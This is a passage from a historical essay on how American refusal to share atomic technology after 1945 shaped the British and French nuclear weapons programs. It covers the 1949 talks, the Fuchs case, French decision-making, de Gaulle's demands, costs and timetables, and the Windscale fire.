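| Bombs for Britain | American weapons in exchange for British plutonium, with a limited number stored in Britain for use under common war plans | Weapons in exchange for plutonium, with a limited number in Britain and any others in Canada at Britain's disposal; no mention of war plans |
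| Information | Complete exchange | Complete exchange, including peaceful uses |

Britain was therefore willing to postpone a purely British bomb but not to renounce one. Cockcroft and Penney had told Wilson that they could imagine putting off Britain's weapon plans for some time, but warned that it would eventually want its own weapons establishment. The press missed this distinction. *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, said Britain and Canada were ready "to give up any idea of producing bombs of their own". TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* came closer by describing an American takeover of bomb production for at least three years, but it also said the British would suspend atomic production, when they meant to keep their reactors running.

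American officials disagreed about whether this was good enough. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission disliked the three-year period and the silence on war plans. Two State Department officials, Adrian Fisher and Arneson, were more hopeful, and advised on 18 January 1950 that storage and duration looked negotiable. The main remaining problem was Britain's wish to be free to build more plants, which they doubted was worth a quarrel. They pointed out that Britain had uranium ore to bargain with, and that information was of little use to a country forbidden to build the plants that needed it.

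### Why Fuchs ended the talks

In early February 1950 British police arrested Fuchs, who had confessed to spying at Los Alamos during the war. By then he was head of theoretical physics at Harwell.

The Fuchs case damaged the proposed agreement where it was most vulnerable. The plan was to place British scientists throughout the American weapons program, where Fuchs had worked as a British scientist himself, and Wilson had assured Cockcroft and Penney that no area would be closed to them. Acheson had also told Congress that cooperation would rest on comparable standards of security, which was now very hard to argue. The administration needed Congress's support because it had agreed to refer any deal there, and several members had been hostile even before they heard of Fuchs.

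Hewlett and Duncan report that on 2 November 1949, a month before Wilson gave his assurance, the Atomic Energy Commission discussed an FBI letter saying that the British were working on a case of atomic espionage. Wilson himself had drawn attention to it. When the news came out in February, Senator McMahon told his committee that they were apparently "in a hell of a mess". Acheson later wrote, in a passage Brown quotes, that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

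The arrest may only have prevented an agreement that was already unlikely. Hewlett and Duncan think close cooperation was doubtful even without it. Still, by January the two sides were close enough that a deal was at least possible.

### Which decisions refusal could have caused

Two episodes give some support to the view that American refusal led to the British bomb. In 1949, once the Americans offered weapons and information together, London agreed to delay its own bomb, limit its plants and send some of its best people abroad. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he doubted at first that Britain needed its own bomb program. He said that it "should have the art rather than the article", a fair description of latency, the ability to build a bomb without having built one. According to Brown, his adviser Lord Cherwell soon persuaded him that Britain could not rely exclusively on the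 United States.

The other side can reply that Britain kept everything it would need to build a bomb alone later, including its reactors and its right to develop weapons, and that it wanted bombs on British soil. By then the North Atlantic Treaty had given Britain an American commitment, and Attlee later said the lack of one had been his main reason for building the bomb.

The 1949 offer is weak evidence either way about what Britain would have done in 1946. By late 1949 Britain had two reactors well advanced, whereas in April 1946 its program consisted largely of offices and drawings. The offer also wasn't firm. Arneson told the British that his papers did "not represent formal proposals", and when Cockcroft asked whether a binding agreement was possible, the Americans said that it depended on Congress. Britain had already seen two presidents' promises lapse and had good reason to keep its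 options open, so the three-year limit may have reflected distrust as much as ambition.

Truman's refusal and the McMahon Act cannot have caused the British decisions to set up a research establishment and build a first reactor, or the chiefs of staff's original request for bombs, because all of these came earlier. Exclusion from Hanford during the war may have made the British keener on having their own plutonium plants. But given the MAUD report and the hopes for atomic power, Britain would probably have sought the means to make a bomb under almost any American policy.

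The American refusal to share is a more plausible cause of the October 1946 decision to build an enrichment plant, if Bevin really did rescue the plan out of anger at Byrnes. The refusal may also have hastened the January 1947 order to design a weapon, although Bevin would still have objected to an American monopoly even if Congress had repealed the McMahon Act.

The American refusal most clearly affected the kind of program Britain ended up with. Britain had to carry out every stage itself, from processing the ore to assembling the bomb, and after February 1950 Penney's team had no joint program to join. Britain tested its first weapon alone, off the coast of Australia. Under the 1949 terms, the first bombs in British hands would have been American. A purely British bomb would have come later, or perhaps not at all if the two governments had kept renewing the arrangement.

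## How much American refusal contributed to the French bomb

Britain was a partner in the wartime atomic project before the Americans shut it out. France was never a partner, although French physicists had been among the first to recognize uranium's potential. Li (2022), in *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb*, notes that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris held the world's first patent on nuclear explosives, dating from 1939. When Germany invaded France in 1940, two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England with the world's entire supply of heavy water, in 26 canisters.

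Over the next twenty years the United States refused France more than it refused Britain. This affected the French program from the start, when geologists had to look for uranium in France. But French ministers took most of their steps toward a bomb when the United States had not recently refused them anything. Charles de Gaulle, who complained most about American behavior, returned to power after another prime minister had ordered a test.

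### What the United States refused France

The Quebec Agreement's rule against sharing atomic information with third parties had shut France out since 1943. In April 1945 Alsos, an American and British intelligence unit, seized leading German physicists and an experimental reactor in an area that French troops were about to take over. *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (Richelson, 2006) says one purpose was to keep the knowledge from the French.

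Some French scientists already knew a lot about nuclear research. Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron had worked on the joint project in Canada during the war and wanted to go home, but General Groves objected. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) describes a compromise they reached with Washington that let them join the French program but share only what they had worked on themselves. This still left France with access to important knowledge, since Goldschmidt had learned in Canada how to extract plutonium.

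The refusal of uranium was more serious at first. Before the war Joliot-Curie had worked with Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, but after 1945 the Americans and their partners took the company's output. An American intelligence officer concluded in July 1946 that France had no large deposits and could not start an atomic program any time soon. By then the French were already training prospectors. Teams walked across the country in lines, 25 meters apart, taking a radiation reading every few steps. In November 1948 they confirmed an important vein near Limoges, and by 1955 France claimed to be the leading uranium producer in western Europe. The refusal worked for about three years, and it left France with its own uranium supply, on which no foreign government could impose conditions.

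Congress wrote the McMahon Act to treat all foreign countries alike, but later changes favored Britain. In 1957, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the United States and Britain agreed not to share information from their nuclear programs with France or West Germany. Then, on 2 July 1958, an amendment to American law allowed a much fuller exchange with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. Britain met that condition and signed an agreement the next day. France had been working on a bomb for more than three years but had not made enough progress to qualify. An ally could get this help only after making progress on weapons the United States hoped it would not build, which gave France one more reason to test quickly.

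The French had also been asking for a nuclear reactor for submarines since a NATO meeting in December 1957. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, met de Gaulle in Paris three days after the amendment became law and told him that the United States intended to help with submarine propulsion if France wished, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958). De Gaulle took this as a commitment.

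The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959) lists the obstacles to the submarine deal with France as of March 1959. Officials doubted French security. Senator Clinton Anderson and Admiral Hyman Rickover opposed the deal. Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor program, called the submarine "our last major secret". De Gaulle had also just decided to withdraw France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command.

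Farley's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an April meeting at which John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that most of his fellow commissioners opposed sharing a classified reactor, even though security at the French defense ministry now seemed adequate. Livingston Merchant, a senior diplomat, said he had blamed the delays on bureaucracy, law and security when he spoke to the French. He had not mentioned the fleet, but he was confident they "got the point". On 7 May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two governments signed an agreement that let France buy enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. France had to design the reactor itself.

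### How France decided

French governments moved toward a bomb in small steps over more than a decade, and most of those steps were secret.

| Date | Head of government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 1945 | Charles de Gaulle | Creates an atomic energy commission, the CEA |
| 3 July 1952 | Antoine Pinay | Parliament approves a five-year plan to produce plutonium |
| 26 December 1954 | Pierre Mendès France | Ministers and officials back secret work on a bomb |
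| 20 May 1955 | Edgar Faure | A secret agreement provides 100 billion francs for military uses |
| 30 November 1956 | Guy Mollet | A second secret agreement tells the CEA to build a device |
| 11 April 1958 | Félix Gaillard | Orders a test |
| From June 1958 | Charles de Gaulle | Confirms the order and makes it a priority |

De Gaulle's provisional government founded the CEA nine months before Truman signed the McMahon Act. From the start, its official purposes were science, industry and national defense. In practice it did civilian work, because Joliot-Curie, its scientific head, was a Communist who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He said publicly that his staff would refuse if asked to make an atomic bomb. The government dismissed him in 1950.

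The 1952 plan mattered far more for the bomb, although neither the CEA's proposal nor the debate in parliament mentioned weapons. Gaillard, then the junior minister responsible for the CEA, wanted practical results that would justify its budget. In 1951 he asked its scientists to choose between plutonium and enriched uranium as the basis of a French nuclear industry. They chose plutonium, which they knew how to extract thanks to Goldschmidt. They knew little about enrichment, doubted that the government would pay for a plant, and did not have enough natural uranium to feed one.

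The planned reactors were to yield about 45 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough, according to Li, for five or six bombs of the first American type. Francis Perrin, who had replaced Joliot-Curie, had opposed plutonium-producing reactors in July 1951 because of their possible military use. The plan gave France nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without yet having one, much as the reactor that British ministers approved in December 1945 had done for Britain.

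American refusal probably had some influence on this choice. Because of the McMahon Act, the French could not plan on buying enriched fuel. If they had been able to, they might have built fewer natural-uranium reactors, which produced plentiful plutonium. But the British, who already knew how to enrich uranium, had also chosen plutonium for their power program, and Perrin cited their example in favor of the French plan.

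Mendès France called his meeting on 26 December 1954. Two days later the CEA had a secret office for weapons work, with the deliberately dull name Bureau d'études générales (general studies office). (The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates his decisions to 1956, when he was no longer prime minister.) The Faure government's agreement of May 1955 supplied money. The CEA then took on a laboratory near Paris to develop the explosives and began building a research center south of the city, on land the French secret service had helped to buy.

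American intelligence seems to have been slow to notice the French weapons program. Richelson writes that France had still not decided to pursue a weapon by the mid-1950s, and he dates the change to the fall of Mollet's government in 1957. In May of that year, a Central Intelligence Agency bulletin reported that Mollet had given assurances that France would not develop nuclear weapons if there was an early disarmament agreement. Yet six months earlier, his government had signed the agreement to build a device. Li's dates are more convincing because they come from French historians with access to the archives.

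In April 1958 Gaillard, now prime minister, ordered a test for early 1960. His government fell within days. De Gaulle returned to power in June, and on 5 July he told Dulles that France would certainly have atomic bombs, although it might need 25 years to build a significant force. He expected the first explosion "within some months". Nineteen months later, on 13 February 1960, the CEA exploded a plutonium device on a tower in the Algerian desert. Its yield was 60 to 70 kilotons, roughly four times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

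### Refusal as a trigger

American refusal poorly explains the timing of these steps. The Quebec Agreement, the restrictions on returning scientists and the McMahon Act were all in place by the summer of 1946, and no later change to them would account for a French decision in 1952, 1954 or 1955. The Anglo-American understanding of 1957 came a few months before Gaillard's order and could have encouraged him, but Mollet's government had already told the CEA to build a device to test. The "substantial progress" amendment and the failure of the submarine deal came too late to influence any of the Fourth Republic's decisions.

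The American refusal, though constant, still mattered because it left French prime ministers without the option of buying American bombs instead of building their own. De Gaulle told Dulles in 1958 that if France received nuclear weapons, or produced them with American help, "this would be an economy". Refusal therefore made a French bomb more expensive and meant that France had to build it alone. It does not explain why ministers wanted a bomb in 1954, when they had known for eight years that the Americans would not help.

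### Indochina, Germany and Suez

The events of 1954 and 1955 fit the dates better. In May 1954 France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu, and with it the war in Indochina, after Eisenhower declined to send American bombers to relieve the garrison. That October the western allies agreed to let West Germany rearm and join NATO, and it joined in May 1955 despite strong French misgivings. West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, so a French bomb would keep France ahead of a neighbor that had invaded it three times since 1870.

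Both shocks came within months of Mendès France's meeting, and the first secret agreement followed in the same month that West Germany entered NATO. Neither can explain the plutonium plan, which parliament had approved two years earlier, and the case that they mattered rests largely on timing. But it would explain why the government decided to begin work on a weapon when it could have kept accumulating plutonium and left that decision open.

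Many accounts treat Suez as the turning point. In autumn 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. The Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. Eisenhower opposed the invasion and put financial pressure on Britain until the fighting stopped on 6 November. The French concluded that the United States would protect them only when it approved of their actions. Mollet's government signed the second agreement with the CEA 24 days after the ceasefire.

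Suez came nearly two years after Mendès France's meeting and eighteen months after Faure's government provided the money, so the agreement of November 1956 extended an existing program. The crisis may well have changed the mind of Mollet, a Socialist who had shown more interest in disarmament than in bombs. At most, it led him to order a device built when he might otherwise have stopped the research.

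It is also unclear why Suez should have made anyone want a bomb, since Britain already had one and still had to withdraw. Perrin made this point to de Gaulle in a top-secret note of July 1959, citing Britain at Suez to warn that a small nuclear force could not be used in lesser wars "even to resist external pressure". The two allies also drew opposite conclusions from the same humiliation. British ministers worked to repair their relations with Washington and had a nuclear agreement within two years, while French ministers decided to depend on Washington less. Something besides American behavior must account for the difference, and part of it is that Britain had an offer of partnership to accept.

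### Who wanted the bomb

Lawrence Scheinman, an American political scientist, argued in 1965 that the bomb instead grew out of the persistence of a small group of administrators, officers and politicians centered on the CEA. Prime ministers of the Fourth Republic usually lasted less than a year, while the people running the atomic program stayed. Each plant they built made the next step cheaper and easier to approve, and nobody ever had to ask parliament to decide whether France should build a bomb.

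This explains the program's continuity well. Eight prime ministers held office between the plutonium plan and the order to test, and none reversed course. The same few people were also involved repeatedly. Gaillard, for example, promoted the plutonium plan as a junior minister and ordered the test as prime minister.

Pelopidas and Philippe (2021), in *Unfit for purpose*, found a similar pattern in the choice of aircraft and missiles. The government contracted for the first prototype of its nuclear bomber, the Mirage IV, in April 1957, a year before Gaillard's order and well before anyone had worked out what a French nuclear force was for. It had ordered fifty of the planes by November 1961, when General André Puget, chairman of the joint chiefs, wrote to the prime minister that no chief of staff had done any worthwhile study of which weapons France needed. Alain Peyrefitte, one of de Gaulle's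 ministers, later concluded that France had decided on the bomb "under administrative hypnosis".

Momentum cannot explain how the program began. In 1951 Gaillard had to push the CEA's scientists toward large-scale production, and its two successive scientific heads disliked the idea of a bomb. Perrin, the second of them, told de Gaulle six months before the first test that a few atomic weapons risked creating "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". The pressure came from administrators, engineers and soldiers, who needed ministers to find 100 billion francs. American refusal may have given them more influence, since a minister who wanted anything nuclear had to get it from them.

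Historians disagree about how far to trust the standard French account. Much of it comes from a research group led by Maurice Vaïsse, which was part of an international project begun in 1987. Dominique Mongin and Marcel Duval found that French governments were remarkably consistent in wanting to restore France to the ranks of the great powers. According to Li, Austin Cooper argued in a 2022 dissertation that the group's work served to defend the official line.

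Pelopidas and Philippe are harsher, arguing that French officials built the weapons first and found the reasons afterwards, and that later writers turned the result into a "triumphalist narrative". They calculate that the Mirage IV could not reach Moscow even with aerial refueling, and conclude that France had no credible deterrent until at least 1974. Mongin and Vaïsse published a reply in 2023. Pelopidas (2024) has since edited a volume its publisher calls the first non-official history of French nuclear policies.

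The dispute bears more on France's motives than on the dates. If French leaders supplied the strategic reasons later, their complaints about American unreliability may have been partly a justification for something the CEA and the armed forces were already doing. But most of the evidence in *Unfit for purpose* concerns the aircraft and missiles chosen after 1956, and a government can choose unsuitable weapons even when its fears are real. The article therefore weakens the claim that France followed a grand design more than it weakens the claim that ministers in 1954 were worried about Germany or the United States.

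### A great power's weapon

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, uses France as an example of a country that built the bomb for what it symbolized. He suggests that some states acquire nuclear weapons, much as they found national airlines, because their leaders believe a modern state ought to have them. He points out that France's decision of December 1954 came before the Suez crisis, and that other European allies faced the same Soviet threat with the same American guarantee but did not build bombs.

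Plenty of French evidence supports this view. When Zoé, France's first reactor, started up in December 1948, President Vincent Auriol said it would "add to the radiance of France", though it produced very little power. According to a review of her book in Not Even Past, the historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that French leaders turned to technology to recover the standing they had lost through the war and the revolts in their colonies, and that engineering choices became part of a debate about what it meant to be French. De Gaulle said that a great state without nuclear weapons, when others had them, "does not command its own destiny". Even Perrin, who opposed the nuclear force, acknowledged that it would bring diplomatic prestige.

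The desire for national standing is consistent with every French decision from 1945 to 1960. This makes it hard to test as an explanation, because a constant motive cannot explain why ministers acted in 1954 and not in 1950. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several countries, also argues that political and status concerns depend on underlying fears about security. Status and security were closely linked in France, where leaders who remembered 1940 had good reason to think that a country that lost its rank might also lose its territory.

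The French also saw American refusal as a matter of status. Washington made exceptions for Britain from 1954 onward, and by July 1958 the French could see that Britain had a privileged position they lacked. Refusal would still have been a practical problem for France if Washington had kept refusing everyone, but it would have been much less insulting. This resentment came too late to explain why France started a weapons program, but it helps explain how de Gaulle behaved once he was in charge of it.

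### Secrets and control

De Gaulle wanted some things from the Americans more than others. In his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of 25 May 1959, he complained first that the United States meant to keep its nuclear secrets from France, which forced the French to discover them for themselves "at tremendous cost". He wrote that he had nothing to express about this but regret. His tone changed when he turned to the American president's sole right to decide when to use nuclear weapons. He argued that a nuclear war begun by the United States, or against it, would expose France to immediate destruction, and that France could not entrust its survival entirely to another state, however friendly. Until there was an agreement on this, he would not allow American nuclear weapons on French soil unless France had complete control of them.

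He had said much the same to Dulles in July 1958. Dulles offered to train French forces to use American nuclear weapons and to plan in advance so that NATO could fire the weapons during a major attack without waiting for a political decision in Washington. The offer was generous by the standards of the McMahon Act, but de Gaulle replied that weapons France could use only on the order of the United States or of NATO's American commander had "little interest" for him.

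That September de Gaulle proposed a more ambitious solution. In *Letter and memorandum from General de Gaulle to General Eisenhower* (1958), he called for a reform of NATO. He sent the same memorandum to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister. He wanted the United States, Britain and France to form an organization that would decide jointly on global problems, including the use of nuclear weapons. People usually call this a proposal for a three-power "directorate", although *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967) points out that he did not use that word.

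The Americans held some three-way talks but never came close to agreeing. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* lists de Gaulle's demands as nuclear cooperation with a role in decisions on use, a common strategy for regions such as Africa, and organized worldwide consultation among the three powers. It says the United States was "unwilling or unable" to meet them fully. According to Burgess's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Pierre de Leusse, France's representative at NATO, told his American counterpart over lunch that a share in decisions on nuclear use was the key to the whole business, and that manufacturing secrets were not the issue.

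De Gaulle also feared the opposite, that the Americans would not fight at all. In November 1959, in another *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, he reminded Eisenhower that the United States had entered the First World War only in 1917, and the Second when the Germans had already occupied France for eighteen months. He wrote that he did not doubt Eisenhower, but that a French nuclear force would take a long time to build and nobody could tell what American policy would be by then.

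Soviet missiles deepened French doubts about American protection. In 1959 Étienne Manac'h, a French diplomat, told an American colleague that de Gaulle insisted on a French bomb because he expected the United States to become less willing to defend Europe once the Soviet Union could strike American cities. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Stoessel, 1959) records that Manac'h attributed this remark to someone close to de Gaulle. By 1963 de Gaulle was calling the French force "the starter" in conversation with Peyrefitte, meaning that its use would draw the Americans into a war they might prefer to avoid.

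Doubt about the American guarantee mattered more to de Gaulle than the refusal to share technology. He treated the withheld secrets mainly as an added expense for France. His statements may understate how much he wanted the technology, since he was proud and was bargaining with Eisenhower. American officials thought the submarine reactor was very important to him, and he told Eisenhower that the whole question "would appear quite differently" if the United States had let France benefit from its achievements. But he never offered to give up a French bomb in exchange for information, and his conditions for accepting American weapons were always about who controlled them.

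The balance is harder to judge for the Fourth Republic, because its prime ministers left no comparable letters to an American president. The decisions of 1954 and 1956 fall close to Dien Bien Phu and Suez, which both concerned American support in a crisis, but not to any American refusal to share technology. This suggests that doubt about American protection mattered more than refused technology to these prime ministers too, though they were also concerned about Germany and France's rank.

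To prevent the French bomb, an American president would therefore have had to offer much more than information. De Gaulle was asking for a share in the decision to start a nuclear war, which no president was likely to grant. A stronger promise of protection would not have satisfied him either, because he thought a promise would survive a change of president only by luck.

### The offer of Polaris

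The Americans eventually offered France substantial help. For a while they refused to supply even some non-nuclear equipment. Time mentions aircraft navigation systems, and the Americans later withheld large computers too. In autumn 1962, however, Washington announced that it would sell France a nuclear submarine. A second Time report took this as a sign that the Americans were coming to accept a nuclear France, but warned that Congress might still block the sale. That December, after agreeing at Nassau to supply Britain with Polaris missiles, Kennedy offered them to de Gaulle on similar terms.

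De Gaulle rejected the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963 (*The Gaullist Gambit*, 2026), where he also vetoed British entry into the European Economic Community. France had neither the submarines to carry Polaris nor warheads that would fit it, so the missiles were of little immediate use. They also came with an expectation that France would assign them to a NATO force, and de Gaulle saw such schemes as an American attempt to gain control of French weapons.

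An earlier episode suggests that France still wanted American help at that point. A Wilson Center record of a discussion among senior American officials, held while Thomas Gates was defense secretary between 1959 and 1961, mentions a French offer of full cooperation in NATO in return for Polaris missiles without warheads. Nothing came of the offer. The French were thus willing to buy the same missile when they thought they could put their own warheads on it and decide when to fire it. If Eisenhower had accepted, France would have saved a great deal of money on rockets and still had its own bomb.

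## What refusal cost in time, money and safety, and what it spread

By the time Kennedy offered Polaris to London and Paris, both allies had tested bombs that American policy had failed to prevent. Historians who disagree about why the two countries built them accept this, but they differ on what the American refusal to share achieved. It may have given the United States some useful years, or it may mostly have made two friendly governments spend money and take risks they could have avoided.

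### Three timetables

The dates below start when each government committed itself to building a bomb. For the United States, that was Roosevelt's approval of an urgent effort in October 1941; for Britain, the GEN 163 meeting of January 1947; and for France, Mendès France's meeting of December 1954. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which makes it far more powerful than an atomic bomb. The table leaves out enlarged atomic bombs with a little fusion added.

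| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | October 1941 | January 1947 | December 1954 |
| First test | July 1945 | October 1952 | February 1960 |
| Decision to first test | 3 years 9 months | 5 years 9 months | 5 years 2 months |
| First true hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1957 | August 1968 |
| First test to hydrogen bomb | 7 years 4 months | 5 years 1 month | 8 years 6 months |
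| Cost as a share of national output | About 0.25% (1942–45) | About 0.1% (1946–53) | No sound figure |

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly 0.25% of American output over the same four years (some $800 billion). Britain spent about £108 million between 1946 and 1953, roughly 0.1% of its output over those eight years (about £105 billion). Of that, £72 million went on production, almost £27 million on research at Harwell and £9.5 million on the weapons establishment. Some of Harwell's work was civilian, so the share spent on the bomb was lower. France's CEA used the same plants for civil and military work, so any French figure depends on how the costs are divided between the two.

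Britain took two years longer than the United States to build a bomb and spent a much smaller share of its income. The Americans were at war, had plenty of money and tried every route to fissile material at once. France looks quicker than Britain mainly because its plutonium plan was already two and a half years old when Mendès France called his meeting.

### Rebuilding from memory

Withholding documents from Britain did not take away what British scientists had already learned. After the McMahon Act, Britons still working in the United States lost access even to papers they had written themselves a few days earlier, but they remembered most of the contents when they went home.

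William Penney had seen more of the American bomb program than most British scientists. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*, he went to Los Alamos as a specialist on ocean waves and became one of five people who guided the laboratory's main decisions. He watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane and then surveyed the damage on the ground. Groves thought well enough of him to ask for his help with the American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, so Penney was working for the Americans while Truman refused Attlee and Congress passed the Act.

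Penney began to assemble a British team in June 1947. By 1 July he had written a paper that described the American plutonium bomb, divided the job of copying it into tasks and listed the questions that still needed research. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the paper was about as detailed as the description Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. The strictest secrecy law in American history therefore came too late to stop either Britain or the Soviet Union from starting with much the same outline.

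According to NDA Archives' *1940s*, the government divided the work into three groups, with John Cockcroft leading research, Christopher Hinton production and Penney weapons. Cockcroft had directed the wartime laboratory in Montreal. Hinton, an industrial engineer, had to build the kinds of plants that the Americans had let almost no Britons see.

Britain's wartime experience explains much of why some parts of the work went more smoothly than others. The Montreal scientists had devised their own way of extracting plutonium and tested it on a single used fuel rod from Hanford. The factory that Hinton built from this tiny experiment ran for twelve years, beat its production targets, and also recovered the uranium, which the Americans were wasting at Hanford. By contrast, the British mission had not worked on one small radioactive component of the bomb, and the new plant for it produced enough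 only just before the test. Canada helped fill some gaps by supplying irradiated fuel and plutonium for experiments, since American law did not bind the Canadians.

France had a few scientists who had worked in Canada during the war, but none who had worked at Los Alamos. Groves had let them learn about reactors and plutonium chemistry, so French engineers began with those and had to work out the weapon later for themselves. The engineers' own aims also had some influence on France's path. *Political Designs*, a study of two French reactors of the period, argues that engineers and managers built their political aims into the designs. Because governments changed so often in the 1950s, these reactors then helped to shape national policy.

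### How much time refusal bought

The date of Britain's first test depended heavily on how soon it could produce plutonium. Ministers approved a reactor in December 1945, but builders did not start work at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, until September 1947. In the meantime, engineers changed their minds about how to cool the reactor, and Lord Portal began to doubt whether Britain should build one. He had heard about serious trouble with the Hanford reactors, and Groves advised him against building one in May 1946.

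The two Windscale reactors started up in October 1950 and June 1951. Their designers had miscalculated, so the reactors produced less plutonium than planned, and getting enough to Penney by his deadline of 1 August 1952 took extraordinary measures. On 3 October his team carried out the test, Operation Hurricane, exploding the bomb aboard HMS Plym, a frigate anchored off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia. The yield was about 25 kilotons. The British would have preferred to use the American test site in the Pacific.

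Hinton's engineers could have settled the reactor design sooner and avoided some of the errors if they had had American data. But the data would not have provided steel, coal or skilled workers. Penney had estimated he needed 220 staff and turned out to need nearly 500. The Royal Air Force refused to give up the first airfield chosen for his laboratory, and builders did not hand over the plutonium building at the second, Aldermaston, until April 1952.

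American refusal probably accounts for one or two of the seven years between the end of the war and Hurricane, Britain's first nuclear test, with poverty, late decisions and poor organization accounting for the rest. The joint program that the American and British governments discussed in 1949 suggests a similar figure, because if they had agreed to it, Britain might have had American bombs on its soil a year or two before it tested its own.

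The Americans seem to have gained little from this delay. The RAF received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but had no aircraft that could carry them until 1955. Bombs built two years earlier would mostly have spent two more years in storage.

Refusal explains even less of the French delay, at least for the atomic bomb. Nine years passed between the founding of the CEA and Mendès France's meeting. The Americans and their partners kept Congolese uranium from France throughout, but French prospectors found a supply at home after three years. No French government wanted to produce plutonium on an industrial scale until 1952, so the shortage mostly affected years when France would not have been building a bomb anyway.

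### Hydrogen bombs and Pierrelatte

A month after Hurricane, the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb. Penney's achievement now looked dated, and British hopes that it would restore the partnership soon faded. What the British remembered from Los Alamos was much less useful for building a hydrogen bomb, because they had left before the Americans made their most important advances.

The Cabinet agreed in July 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb. The first attempt, in the spring of 1957, fell well short, but Penney's scientists succeeded that November and did better in April 1958. Full American cooperation resumed that July. Britain took just over three years from the decision to match the most advanced type of American weapon without American designs, although Penney had feared that the country could not afford it.

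France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, far longer than Britain. One reason was that it lacked highly enriched uranium. Britain had been making it since 1954 at Capenhurst, a plant that drew on British wartime research. France had no such research, and its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley did not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1967. French scientists also spent years on the wrong theoretical approaches, and the government gave priority to atomic bombs for the Mirage IV. Refusal probably explains several of those years, since access to either American fuel or British knowledge would have removed a serious obstacle.

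In April 1963, a Central Intelligence Agency article reported that technical problems and rising costs might force France to reconsider its nuclear force. The article, which is among the documents collected by Richelson, added that the French might be looking for ways to narrow their differences with the alliance to get technical help. But de Gaulle, who had rejected Polaris three months earlier, kept paying for the program.

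Washington also put considerable effort into watching an ally it would not help. American satellites photographed Pierrelatte, and ships and aircraft collected data on French tests. In May 1964, U-2 aircraft flew twice from an aircraft carrier over the new French test site at Mururoa in the Pacific, the only operational spy flights over a target that U-2s ever made from a carrier. The Americans would probably have spied on France anyway, but they could have learned some of this by asking if the two countries had been partners.

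### Did the McMahon Act cause the Windscale fire?

In October 1957 one of the Windscale piles caught fire, in the worst nuclear accident in British history. A popular and partly true explanation is that the McMahon Act kept American knowledge about reactors from British engineers, who then built a dangerous one.

Each Windscale pile was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels full of uranium in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels and up a 400-foot chimney, at two tons a second according to Nuclear Engineering International. The graphite slowed the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going, but the neutrons also knocked carbon atoms out of place. Displaced atoms store energy, and if many slip back at once, the graphite can suddenly become very hot. The physicist Eugene Wigner had discovered this effect while working on the American program. The operators periodically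 heated the core on purpose to let the energy out gradually, a procedure they called a Wigner release.

American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) describes how operators tried a release on 7 October and heated the core a second time on the 8th. By the 10th, fuel was burning in about 120 channels. Workers tried to push the burning cans out with steel rods, and they tried carbon dioxide, which made little difference. The next morning Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, used water despite a considerable risk of explosion. The water had no effect until he switched off the fans feeding the flames, and then the fire died.

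The authorities banned milk from 17 nearby farms, and later from an area of about 500 square kilometers, because of radioactive iodine. Calculations based on the amount of radiation suggest around 100 eventual deaths from cancer, but later studies of the population found no such increase in cancer deaths.

The best evidence against the McMahon Act concerns how Britain cooled its reactors. The American reactors at Hanford used water, which had to be very pure and was needed in large amounts. They also needed a remote site, because a reactor of that type could run out of control if the water supply failed. In crowded Britain the only suitable places were in the north and west of Scotland. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use gas instead. The engineers' first choice was helium, which does not burn or help anything else to burn. But most of the world's helium came from the United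 States, and under the Act the Americans would not supply it for making weapons, so the British used air.

The British still had a choice of coolant. Their next plutonium reactors, at Calder Hall beside Windscale, used carbon dioxide, which Britain could make for itself. The British chose air for Windscale because it was simpler and the government wanted plutonium quickly. Better contact with the Americans would not have prevented this choice, since they had built an air-cooled graphite reactor of their own at Oak Ridge during the war.

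Information about graphite did reach Britain, though late and in pieces. Portal knew by 1946 that radiation damage had nearly shut down Hanford. Walter Zinn, a leading American reactor designer, visited in 1948 and told the British enough to make them change the layout of graphite blocks that workers were already machining. Some accounts say that Americans also warned them that energy stored in the graphite could start a fire. Yet Nuclear Engineering International says the piles were built before anyone knew that this energy, called Wigner energy, had to be released, and the operators were certainly surprised when the second pile heated up for no obvious reason soon after it started. Most likely, the British knew that radiation damaged graphite but had not understood what this would mean in daily operation. The refusal to share probably did the most harm by preventing regular talks with American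 operators, which would have helped the British more than an occasional visitor could.

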